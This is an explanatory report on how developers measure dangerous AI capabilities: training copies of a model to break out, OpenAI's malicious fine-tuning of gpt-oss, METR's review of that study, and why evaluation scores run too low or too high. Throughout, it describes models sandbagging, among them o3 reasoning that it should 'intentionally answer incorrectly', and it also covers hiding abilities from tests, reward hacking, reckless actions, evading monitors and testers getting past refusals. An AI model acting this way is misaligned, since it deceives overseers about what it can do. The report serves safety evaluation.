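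The developer should test the finished model, but the model might hide its ability to break out, and fine-tuning it on breaking out might teach it how. Anthropic ran into this problem in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, when it tested whether the model could complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic didn't fine-tune the model on the task, so it couldn't rule out sandbagging, but it thought simple versions of such training "would elicit unrealistic overperformance". A developer also can't test a model it hasn't trained yet.

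Another approach uses the developer's own training process as the reference point. The developer deliberately trains copies of the model to break out, measures how much training that takes, and compares that amount with what the model gets in ordinary training.

### The parts of training pressure

To make that comparison, the developer has to measure training pressure, which is how strongly a training process pushes a model towards an ability. This pressure depends largely on what the developer rewards. In the deliberate training, the model's score can depend entirely on whether it breaks out, while in ordinary training it depends mostly on whether the program works, and breaking out helps only occasionally. The pressure also depends on the number of episodes and the share of them in which breaking out could help.

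These quantities can be combined into a rough dose:

$$D = N \times f \times d$$

Here *N* is the number of episodes and *f* is the share of them in which the ability could affect the score. The directness, *d*, is the size of the ability's effect on the score in those episodes, relative to the total variation in scores. It equals 1 if nothing else affects the score. *D* is the number of episodes of fully direct training that would put about the same pressure on the model.

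The use of *d* follows an estimate in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Suppose one influence on the reward has a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the whole reward. Redwood estimates that this influence then changes the model about as much over *N* training episodes as it would over *N*/10,000 episodes where it alone affects the reward. The estimate holds in theory for the simplest kind of reinforcement learning with very small updates. Redwood knew of no strong evidence against it, but suspected that the teams training frontier models know much more about this.

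The formula leaves out the training method and the starting model, so the test should keep both the same as in real training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning may discover strategies no human demonstrated, which makes supervised fine-tuning a poor substitute for it. The starting model matters because a model that can almost break out already will need a smaller dose.

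### A worked example

In a dose-response experiment, the developer trains separate copies of a model at increasing doses and looks for the dose at which the ability appears. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ordinary training | Deliberate training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 20 million | 1,000 to 64,000 |
| Share in which breaking out could affect the score | 0.1% | 100% |
| Directness | 0.05 | 1 |
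| Dose | 1,000 | 1,000 to 64,000 |

Ordinary training includes 20,000 episodes in which breaking out could help. Breaking out has only a small effect on the score, so these episodes are equivalent to 1,000 episodes of direct training. The developer then tests each copy on restricted systems that it kept out of the training, and treats a success rate of 20% as dangerous.

| Dose of deliberate training | Success rate on held-out systems |
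|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 4,000 | 3% |
| 16,000 | 5% |
| 64,000 | 38% |

The success rate crosses the threshold somewhere between 16,000 and 64,000 episodes. Dividing by the real dose gives

$$\frac{16{,}000}{1{,}000}=16 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{64{,}000}{1{,}000}=64$$

so the ability takes between 16 and 64 times as much pressure as ordinary training applies. The developer should rely on the lower figure, or train more copies at doses in between.

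A sudden rise like this one is plausible in reinforcement learning. While the model rarely succeeds, training has little to reinforce, but each improvement produces more successes for the next round. So several flat results in a row don't guarantee that the next dose will be safe. The developer should also train several copies at each dose.

The ratio is also only as accurate as the estimate of the real dose. Suppose breaking out could actually help in 0.5% of ordinary episodes, with a directness of 0.2. The real dose would then be 20,000, and the ratio would fall to between 0.8 and 3.2, so ordinary training might already have produced the ability. A cautious developer would calculate the dose from the highest values it can't rule out.

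### What a failure or a success proves

Suppose instead that no copy had scored above 5%, even at 64,000 episodes. If training aimed directly at an ability fails to produce it, much weaker pressure of the same kind probably won't produce it either. The failure would therefore be evidence that the finished model lacks the ability, and this evidence doesn't depend on the finished model trying its best on a test.

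The developer still has to show that the deliberate training worked. To check this, it could use the same method to teach another copy a harmless skill of similar difficulty. If that fails too, the method is probably at fault. The developer also has to rule out exploration hacking, in which the copies fail on purpose.

Direct training can also be weaker than ordinary training. The 64,000 attempts may teach the model nothing if it never breaks out, but 20 million ordinary programming episodes could teach it the networking and debugging skills that breaking out requires. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* similarly argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities when it is combined with something that brings new behaviour within reach. The developer can account for this by repeating the experiment on a copy saved late in the ordinary run,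 which will already have learned those skills.

Success at 64,000 episodes shows only that training can give this model the ability. The developer needs the ratio to judge whether ordinary training has already done so. A ratio of 16 is reassuring if the estimate of the real dose is accurate to within a factor of two or three. If the ability had appeared at 500 episodes, half the real dose, the developer should expect the finished model to have it and should distrust a low score. If the model could break out before any deliberate training, it would already have the ability, whatever the ratio.

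None of these ratios helps against theft, because a thief who has the weights can run all 64,000 episodes on purpose.

OpenAI has used this kind of comparison on its own models. During some of its reinforcement learning, AI graders could accidentally see the written reasoning of the model they were grading. Training can make that reasoning less revealing, so OpenAI investigated whether this had happened. By Redwood's account, nearly all of OpenAI's experiments applied the pressure to more samples than were affected in the training of any released model. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, but warned that training may change other properties, including those that worried it most, at different speeds. A developer therefore can't measure the amount of training needed for one ability and assume it holds for another.

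### Experiments that varied the dose

Published experiments have mostly varied the amount of harmful fine-tuning data and measured unwanted tendencies rather than hazardous abilities. Many study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They are still useful for designing dose-response tests because they show how easily a tester can choose the wrong amount of data.

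*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on data that was between 1% and 99% harmful, then measuring how much more self-interested the model had become. When up to 75% of the data was harmful, the change was at most about 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. It was about 9 points at 90% and 12 to 14 points at 99% and above. Readings of the unmodified model had varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so this comparison couldn't have detected an effect smaller than that.

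That apparent threshold came from tests with the model's reasoning switched on. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models became steadily more self-interested as the harmful share rose. A developer who had tested only with reasoning on might have concluded that a harmful share of 75% was safe.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found harm at a much lower proportion of bad data. When just 10% of the training data was incorrect, fine-tuned models did far worse than the original GPT-4o on both performance and safety. The two studies used different models, data and measurements, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But a developer who used a threshold from either one could be badly wrong about its own model.

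The share of training data that is harmful may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models trained only on harmful financial, medical or sports data with models trained on that data plus unrelated conversations. Adding the conversations lowered the harmful share but in some cases reduced the misbehaviour only slightly, and it didn't eliminate it. The type of harmful data mattered much more. If 1,000 harmful examples do about the same damage alone as they do among 10,000 harmless ones, the developer should count the harmful examples instead, and a huge ordinary training run might not dilute the effect of a few bad episodes.

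The length of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested more than a million responses from GPT-4o and 12 open models, including copies saved at different points in training. Misalignment resulted from overtraining and emerged late, after the models had learned the task. A developer who stopped training a test model as soon as it learned the target task could miss a side effect that a longer real run would produce.

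Real training may also reduce misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A test that ends with the harmful training could therefore overstate how much a model would misbehave after further ordinary training. This offers less reassurance about dangerous abilities, because unrelated training can bring back suppressed knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues found.

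### Pressure from other tasks

The dose formula covers only episodes in which the developer knows the ability could affect the score. The developer may overlook other episodes in which it could, and a model may also develop the ability from tasks that never reward it.

Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for pressures it might have overlooked by checking whether any training environments might reward seeking power or pursuing goals that extend well beyond the task into the real world. None of the environments scored highly. Anthropic also monitored the training, and tested its monitor on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. For about 90% of the types of reward hacking tested, the monitor caught enough examples to flag a severe problem. The types it missed included cases in which a model completed only the part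 of a task that would count towards its score.

On this basis, Anthropic judged that its environments didn't encourage power-seeking of a kind that would contribute much to the dangers it was considering. That argument is reasonable for direct rewards, but weaker for abilities or habits that spread from other tasks. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult work. Anthropic attributed this mainly to "accidental misgeneralization", meaning that the model applied what it had learned in training to new situations in a way nobody intended. Anthropic wouldn't expect to see this directly in the training data.

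Anthropic researchers found that models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks in the company's real training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI followed this up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, working outside any company's production training. They released their code and some of the trained models, so other researchers can study how the effect spreads without access to a company's secrets.

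Tracing a behaviour to its source is hard even for the developer. After a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic searched the model's training for what had caused its biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single cause. Without knowing the source of the pressure, a developer can't use it to calculate how much training a test should apply.

The developer can still run a broader test. In the programming example, it could train copies of the model on many related tasks, such as diagnosing network faults and working around missing software, without ever rewarding a break-out. If the copies still become better at breaking out, the ability transfers, and the developer can count those tasks towards the real dose. Without such a test, a ratio of 16 applies only to the direct rewards.

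### Larger runs and hidden numbers

A ratio also applies to only one model and one training run. If the developer's next run has ten times as many episodes of the same kind, the real dose rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the lower ratio falls from 16 to 1.6. A more capable starting model may also need a smaller dose, which would reduce the ratio further.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast part of this change. Their method relies on the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found, that task training lets weaker models beat chance on a test. The more examples a model trains on, the weaker it can be and still do so. The researchers measured a model's general quality by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text. They then modelled the loss at which a model first beats chance as

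$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

In this formula, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants that they fitted to the results of many fine-tuning runs. They extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt to estimate how good a model must be to do the task without fine-tuning.

They tried this on four standard tests, including school maths and academic multiple-choice questions, using partly trained versions of an open model. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. A developer could use the same method to forecast when a hazardous ability will appear without deliberate training. But the developer's next model may use more than four times as much computing power, and the curve may not have the same shape for cyberattacks as for school maths.

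Additional ordinary training doesn't always strengthen an unwanted ability. OpenAI measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, an ability that might help them evade monitoring. Larger models were somewhat better at this, but models quickly got worse with more post-training. The developer should measure the ability in copies saved throughout a real run, instead of assuming that it grows with the number of training episodes.

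For outsiders, the main obstacle is that developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood had to guess the size. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the evidence couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning had changed 1% of those scores. Multiplying the two gives only 0.015% of the training, but that would be 1.5 billion tokens if the whole run involved ten trillion, as Redwood guessed it might have.

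Redwood considered it plausible that even this small fraction involved more reinforcement learning, on a more capable starting model, than almost any published research on the question. If an academic experiment fails to produce an ability, that may therefore be weak evidence about a frontier company's training, because the experiment could have used less reinforcement learning. Only the developer's own staff could check this, and Redwood notes that they treat the scale of such training as commercially sensitive.

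Developers can also be wrong about how much of a given kind of training their models received. Anthropic made a mistake similar to OpenAI's, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* called it at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. Anthropic first reported that the error had affected about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's later estimates of the affected episodes it had trained on, which range from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more sources of the problem after believing it had removed almost all of them.

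A developer could publish its ratio with an uncertainty range and keep the size of the run secret. Outside reviewers could check the calculation under a confidentiality agreement, much as METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. They would need to see the training records as well as the final figure, because the largest errors are probably in the estimate of the real dose.

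## What happened when a developer trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible?

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested them. It did this because it could not withdraw the weights once they were published, and because refusals do little to stop someone who can retrain the model. Developers of earlier open models had estimated the danger by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study at OpenAI, call their method malicious fine-tuning, and theirs is the fullest published account of a developer doing it to its own model.

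The training greatly raised some biology scores but hardly changed the cybersecurity scores. OpenAI concluded that both copies were still below High, the level at which a model would, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology decision was closer, since OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that domain.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

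The reference actor was a technically skilled group with good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on hazardous subjects, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Wallace and colleagues assumed this group lacked both the expertise and the computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The part about computing power is debatable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum. A group with that much money would probably be held back more by its lack of data and engineering experience, and by the cost of failed attempts.

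OpenAI's own researchers acted as the attackers and used the company's most effective reinforcement-learning methods. They were probably better at training models than any group of the kind they described, though a group with its own virologists might have had better data. They published only high-level details to avoid helping real attackers, and OpenAI put off estimating what the training would cost an outsider, so readers can't tell how much of the seven-figure budget the training would have used.

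The first stage of training used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. With some adjustment of the training settings, this training did not lower the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The second stage used reinforcement learning on tasks from the hazardous domain. The model had a web browser for biology tasks, and a browser and command line for cybersecurity tasks.

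OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning for it because they judged the model to be well short of the High threshold in that category. The model's ordinary training had also included many software and research tasks, so they expected little gain from more training of that kind.

### Biology

The biology training used public question sets, some of OpenAI's internal ones, and the browsing exercises used to develop its Deep Research tool. Early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. So the researchers had o3, an OpenAI model released earlier in 2025, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

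They relied on four main tests:

| Test | What it asks | Expert scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers on how to fix errors in published procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Lower |
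| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Lower |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, the test most directly about biological attacks, because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the experts, a result that a tester with only the released version would not have seen. The other three tests use harmless stand-in questions, which the model seldom refused, so removing refusals could do little to raise those scores.

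The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge may not be real. OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that o3 was still the best model on that test. But the card covers the release version, while Wallace and colleagues used a near-final one, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable.

The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable of the open models, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, it was within the margin of error of both those models and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had a statistically significant lead only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss also had one. SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

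Wallace and colleagues also tried having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer, which didn't help. To examine the effect of filtering hazardous biology from gpt-oss's original training data, they compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had about twice as much biology in its training data. With its refusals removed, o4-mini did no better on biology. They took this as a sign that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. This evidence is indirect because nobody trained gpt-oss on those texts.

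### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. Most were at high-school or college level. The researchers used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final score. Solutions to many of these puzzles are online, so the researchers blocked every website they could find that contained one.

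The model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained 3 points below o3's. The researchers also tested it on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. Four of these were easy and one was of medium difficulty. No model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but the model card reports none even with hints.

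OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than 4 points to its score.

A real attacker could also keep trying until something works. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the professional scores:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

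Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* allows for a model that tends to repeat its mistakes. If attempts were independent, *α* would be 1. Based on the fitted curve, the model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If *α* were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, those 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones.

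Someone working on their own computers to find flaws in open-source code could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The estimate is also rough, because the researchers chose a formula that eventually reaches 100%. If gpt-oss can't solve some of the challenges at all, it could need far more than 367 attempts to reach 75%, or might never reach it.

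### Why training helped in one domain and hardly in the other

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model skipped browsing 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

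Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking itself. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, guessed at answers and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work on its own, and further training on 264 puzzles did not fix these faults. This fits METR's tentative conclusion from its GPT-4 experiment that outsiders will struggle to improve a model much once its developer has trained it competently.

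Another possible explanation is that the cybersecurity training was too weak. Wallace and colleagues left out the fine-tuned model's scores on the high-school and college challenges because they had trained it on them, so readers can't tell whether the model learned very little or couldn't apply what it learned.

Refusals may also have mattered more than OpenAI thought. Meta later used gpt-oss-120b as a comparison model in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). On some hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b described a general strategy without carrying out any of the steps. Meta calls these possible "soft refusals", which a count of outright refusals would miss, and suggests they may help explain why gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard challenges.

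### What a determined attacker might do better

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why their scores may be too low. Their training sets were small and had gaps. The cybersecurity set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They did no additional pretraining, so they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their scaffolds were also basic, while other researchers had improved scores with scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of a task to other agents.

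The simple scaffolds are probably the most serious of these weaknesses for a model with published weights, because people will keep inventing better scaffolds. A scaffold that managed the time limits and stopped the model from giving up could correct some of the faults that held gpt-oss back.

Another problem is that the researchers compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with other open models in more or less their ordinary state, because they lacked the resources to give every rival the same malicious fine-tuning. They did test Perplexity's Deep Research, which appears to be DeepSeek R1 with a browser, to estimate what browsing would add. On the whole, the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. This makes it a cautious test of whether a release adds to the danger, but it can't show how dangerous the rivals already were.

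### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and its remit did not include judging whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. At first, the reviewers saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini.

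METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI fully adopted five of those and partly adopted the other:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Corrected the test and reran all the models |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the procedures with errors inserted by o3 |
| Show how scores change with more running time | Published plots |
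| State the attacker's assumed money, skill and data | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published scores for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Explain what makes a model High | Partly adopted: explained why ProtocolQA was included, but published no clear criteria |

OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's summary add up to 8. The three reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

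ProtocolQA received so much attention because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. The version OpenAI first used overstated performance. Neither METR nor OpenAI says how large the error was, but a large enough error could have caused a false alarm by raising a model's score above the experts' on the only test where it still trailed them.

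An inflated score for o3 could have made a fine-tuned gpt-oss look safely below o3 when it wasn't. OpenAI reran o3 with certain websites blocked so that its score would be comparable. It also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures aren't available online. OpenAI still listed both tests in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* in October 2026.

One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the High criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests didn't. That is a fair reason, but the decision also favoured release, because without ProtocolQA and the new test, little would have kept a model as good as o3 below High.

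METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would classify a model as High. OpenAI described the decision as "a holistic process" that also considers matters such as safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. The model card gives some indicative figures, such as the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench, but even these aren't always clear. The card calls the 54% on ProtocolQA the experts' consensus score, while the paper calls it their 80th percentile.

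This makes the study harder to use as evidence. The fine-tuned model scored below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, but readers can't tell how far below High either model was. They therefore can't judge whether better scaffolds, better data and several more years of attempts would close the gap.

METR also pointed out a case that OpenAI's assumptions excluded. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, and others could then build on it.

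### How quickly o3 became an old yardstick

Scoring below o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but newer models soon far surpassed o3. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 that August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, though still below Critical.

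The existence of better models doesn't by itself invalidate the conclusion about gpt-oss. But anyone assessing a new open model needs to compare it with a stated level of danger rather than with o3, because almost any good model released in late 2026 would outperform o3.

The jump from 27% to 76% came with a new model three months later, while malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss gained a few points at most. An attacker who wants help with cyberattacks might therefore do better to wait for the next open model than to spend a million dollars training gpt-oss.

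### Tests of later open models

OpenAI did not repeat the exercise for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for classifying content. It reasoned in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* that the earlier worst-case results still applied because the new models were fine-tuned from gpt-oss without any extra biology or cybersecurity data. This is sensible as long as the attacker and the available tools are also much the same.

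Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model with open weights. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. That assumption is a weak basis for publishing weights, because an expert could retrain the model and share the new version for anyone to download. Meta acknowledges that a more comprehensive test would include malicious fine-tuning, and plans to add it. The agents in its tests also had only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, though Meta found that successful attempts usually finished well before the limit.

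Thinking Machines, an American AI company, came closer to OpenAI's method with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. The company found that the fine-tuned models gave no help beyond what existing open models offered. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls them "refusal-suppressed variants" and gives no scores for them on these tasks.

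This corresponds to OpenAI's first stage. Thinking Machines doesn't describe any training on hazardous subjects, although it presents the study as a search for worst-case capabilities. The omission might not have changed the result much, since domain training added little to gpt-oss beyond the effects of removing refusals and adding a browser. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for agentic tasks. A model with less of that training could gain more from a second stage.

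Government testers have evaluated several stronger open models, mostly without training them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI could get past this by repeating the request a few times. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

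"Slightly" is plausible if these models respond to training as gpt-oss did. But AISI also notes that it can't tell whether a model stalls partway through an attack because it lacks the hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. Training on long tasks might correct the planning problem, but an experiment with 264 short puzzles is poor evidence of how much it would help.

Later that month, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step practice network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The agencies report no fine-tuning. Moonshot then published the weights, according to TechInformed's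 *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The practice network has no active defenders, and the testers gave Kimi K3 its initial access. Still, it got much further than gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained specifically for hacking a year earlier and which couldn't complete even an easy practice network unaided. Kimi K3 had no such training, and nobody has published how far it would get with the training gpt-oss received. A developer would want to know that before releasing the weights.

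Outsiders have done more fine-tuning on specialised biology models, which are smaller and cheaper to train. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined protein models whose developers had filtered the original training data. The filtering reduced the targeted abilities without much harm to other abilities, but its effect did not always survive fine-tuning. A developer that relies on such a filter should therefore test the model both before and after fine-tuning.

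### A baseline that moves

OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines all gave weight to whether a release would add to the danger from models people could already download, which is a reasonable thing to measure. In the conference version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the "net new harm" from gpt-oss is limited.

But the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test where a score of 60% indicates dangerous capability, and each new release beats the previous best by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the seventh release scores 61%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. The baseline for gpt-oss changed even during the study, when Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out and the researchers added them to the comparison. Meta then included gpt-oss in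 the baseline for its own model.

Open models have since come close to the best closed ones on some programming tasks. When Amazon (2026) released its open model Ergo on 1 December, it reported a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, against 77.9% for the open Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On a benchmark of scientific work at the command line, Ergo scored 21.3% and Kimi 35.7%, far behind Opus at 61.2%. Programming scores don't measure hacking ability, but these make it harder to assume that an open model is well short of a danger threshold. A developer can't test that assumption by comparing its model only with other open ones.

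## What makes a result too low or too high?

OpenAI had to correct ProtocolQA partway through its gpt-oss study because the test overstated what models could do. Tests can also understate what models can do. An AI agent may fail a hacking task because it can't hack or because somebody forgot to install software it needed, and the score is zero either way. To tell which happened, testers have to read the transcript, the record of everything the model read, wrote and did during a run.

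### Which failures should count?

METR sorts failures into three kinds. One is the spurious failure, which a little training, a better scaffold or a bug fix would remove. The same fix would also work on almost any other set of tasks. Examples include a refusal, or an agent submitting an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. METR wants testers to correct every spurious failure in the final test. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, repair the damage and let the model continue from there, or count the run as a success.

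A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model might misunderstand a difficult technical idea or struggle to use something it read earlier. Testers should use a separate set of practice tasks to try to train or equip the model better, but they should count any real failures that remain in the final test.

A trade-off is a failure with an easy fix that could cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on one where a single mistake ruins the attempt. Testers can fix trade-offs whenever they appear, as they would spurious failures, or fix only the most important ones on the practice tasks and leave later failures in the results.

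Whether a failure is spurious or real depends on how widely a fix would apply. If a model doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious, because a paragraph added to every prompt would supply the facts. If it lacks a fact that only one task requires, the failure is real. METR also looks for bad habits, which are mistakes that keep recurring in the same direction and that an attentive person without expertise could correct. Always assuming that tasks are easier than they are is one such habit, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates difficulty probably has poor judgement, which is a real limit.

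METR based these categories on its experience with models. When it published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or run experiments to check whether the three kinds of failure are distinct and respond to fixes as expected.

### Why a score can be too low

Soft refusals, like those Meta suspected in gpt-oss-120b, can make a score too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI underestimated models on a cybersecurity test partly because some stopped engaging with the task. Testers need to read the failed runs, or repeat them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

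Broken tools can matter even more. Kirgis and colleagues report that in some agent evaluations, tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, improved performance on one cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Testers can catch many of these faults by doing a small trial run and reading the error messages before starting the full test.

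A bug can also cut off part of the task instructions, or the instructions may conflict. In one evaluation, the benchmark called for the model to abstain, while the scaffold encouraged it to return as much material as possible. Instructions can come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company running the model, so testers should check the complete text the model received.

If a run ends early, testers should find out why. The model may have stopped before finishing the task, the program may have crashed, or someone may have set the wrong limit. Comparing the tokens used with the token budget will identify many of these runs, though it won't show whether the budget was large enough.

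Testers may also be using a degraded copy of the model. A company that hosts an open model might store its weights at lower precision to save memory, run it with faulty software, or put prompts in the wrong format, and the answers can still look normal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends trying the exploratory questions first and investigating any large departure from published scores. This would catch a badly broken copy, but two to five exploratory questions are far too few to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. A tester who suspects a fault should run a full public benchmark on the hosted copy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists finding a provider with "stable, correct inference" as one of the first steps in evaluating an open model.

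Human demonstrations can teach a model habits that don't suit it, such as doing mental arithmetic instead of writing code, or using a graphical interface instead of a command line. METR classes these habits as trade-offs because a simple fix can overcorrect. Testers can compare the model's scores before and after training on the demonstrations, and read the runs that got worse.

A model that recognises a test may sandbag. In one transcript that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Testers can search a model's reasoning for remarks like this, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes running evaluations, including one of biology knowledge, with the model's internal representations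 of being tested inhibited. If a score rises when these representations are inhibited, the model may have been holding back.

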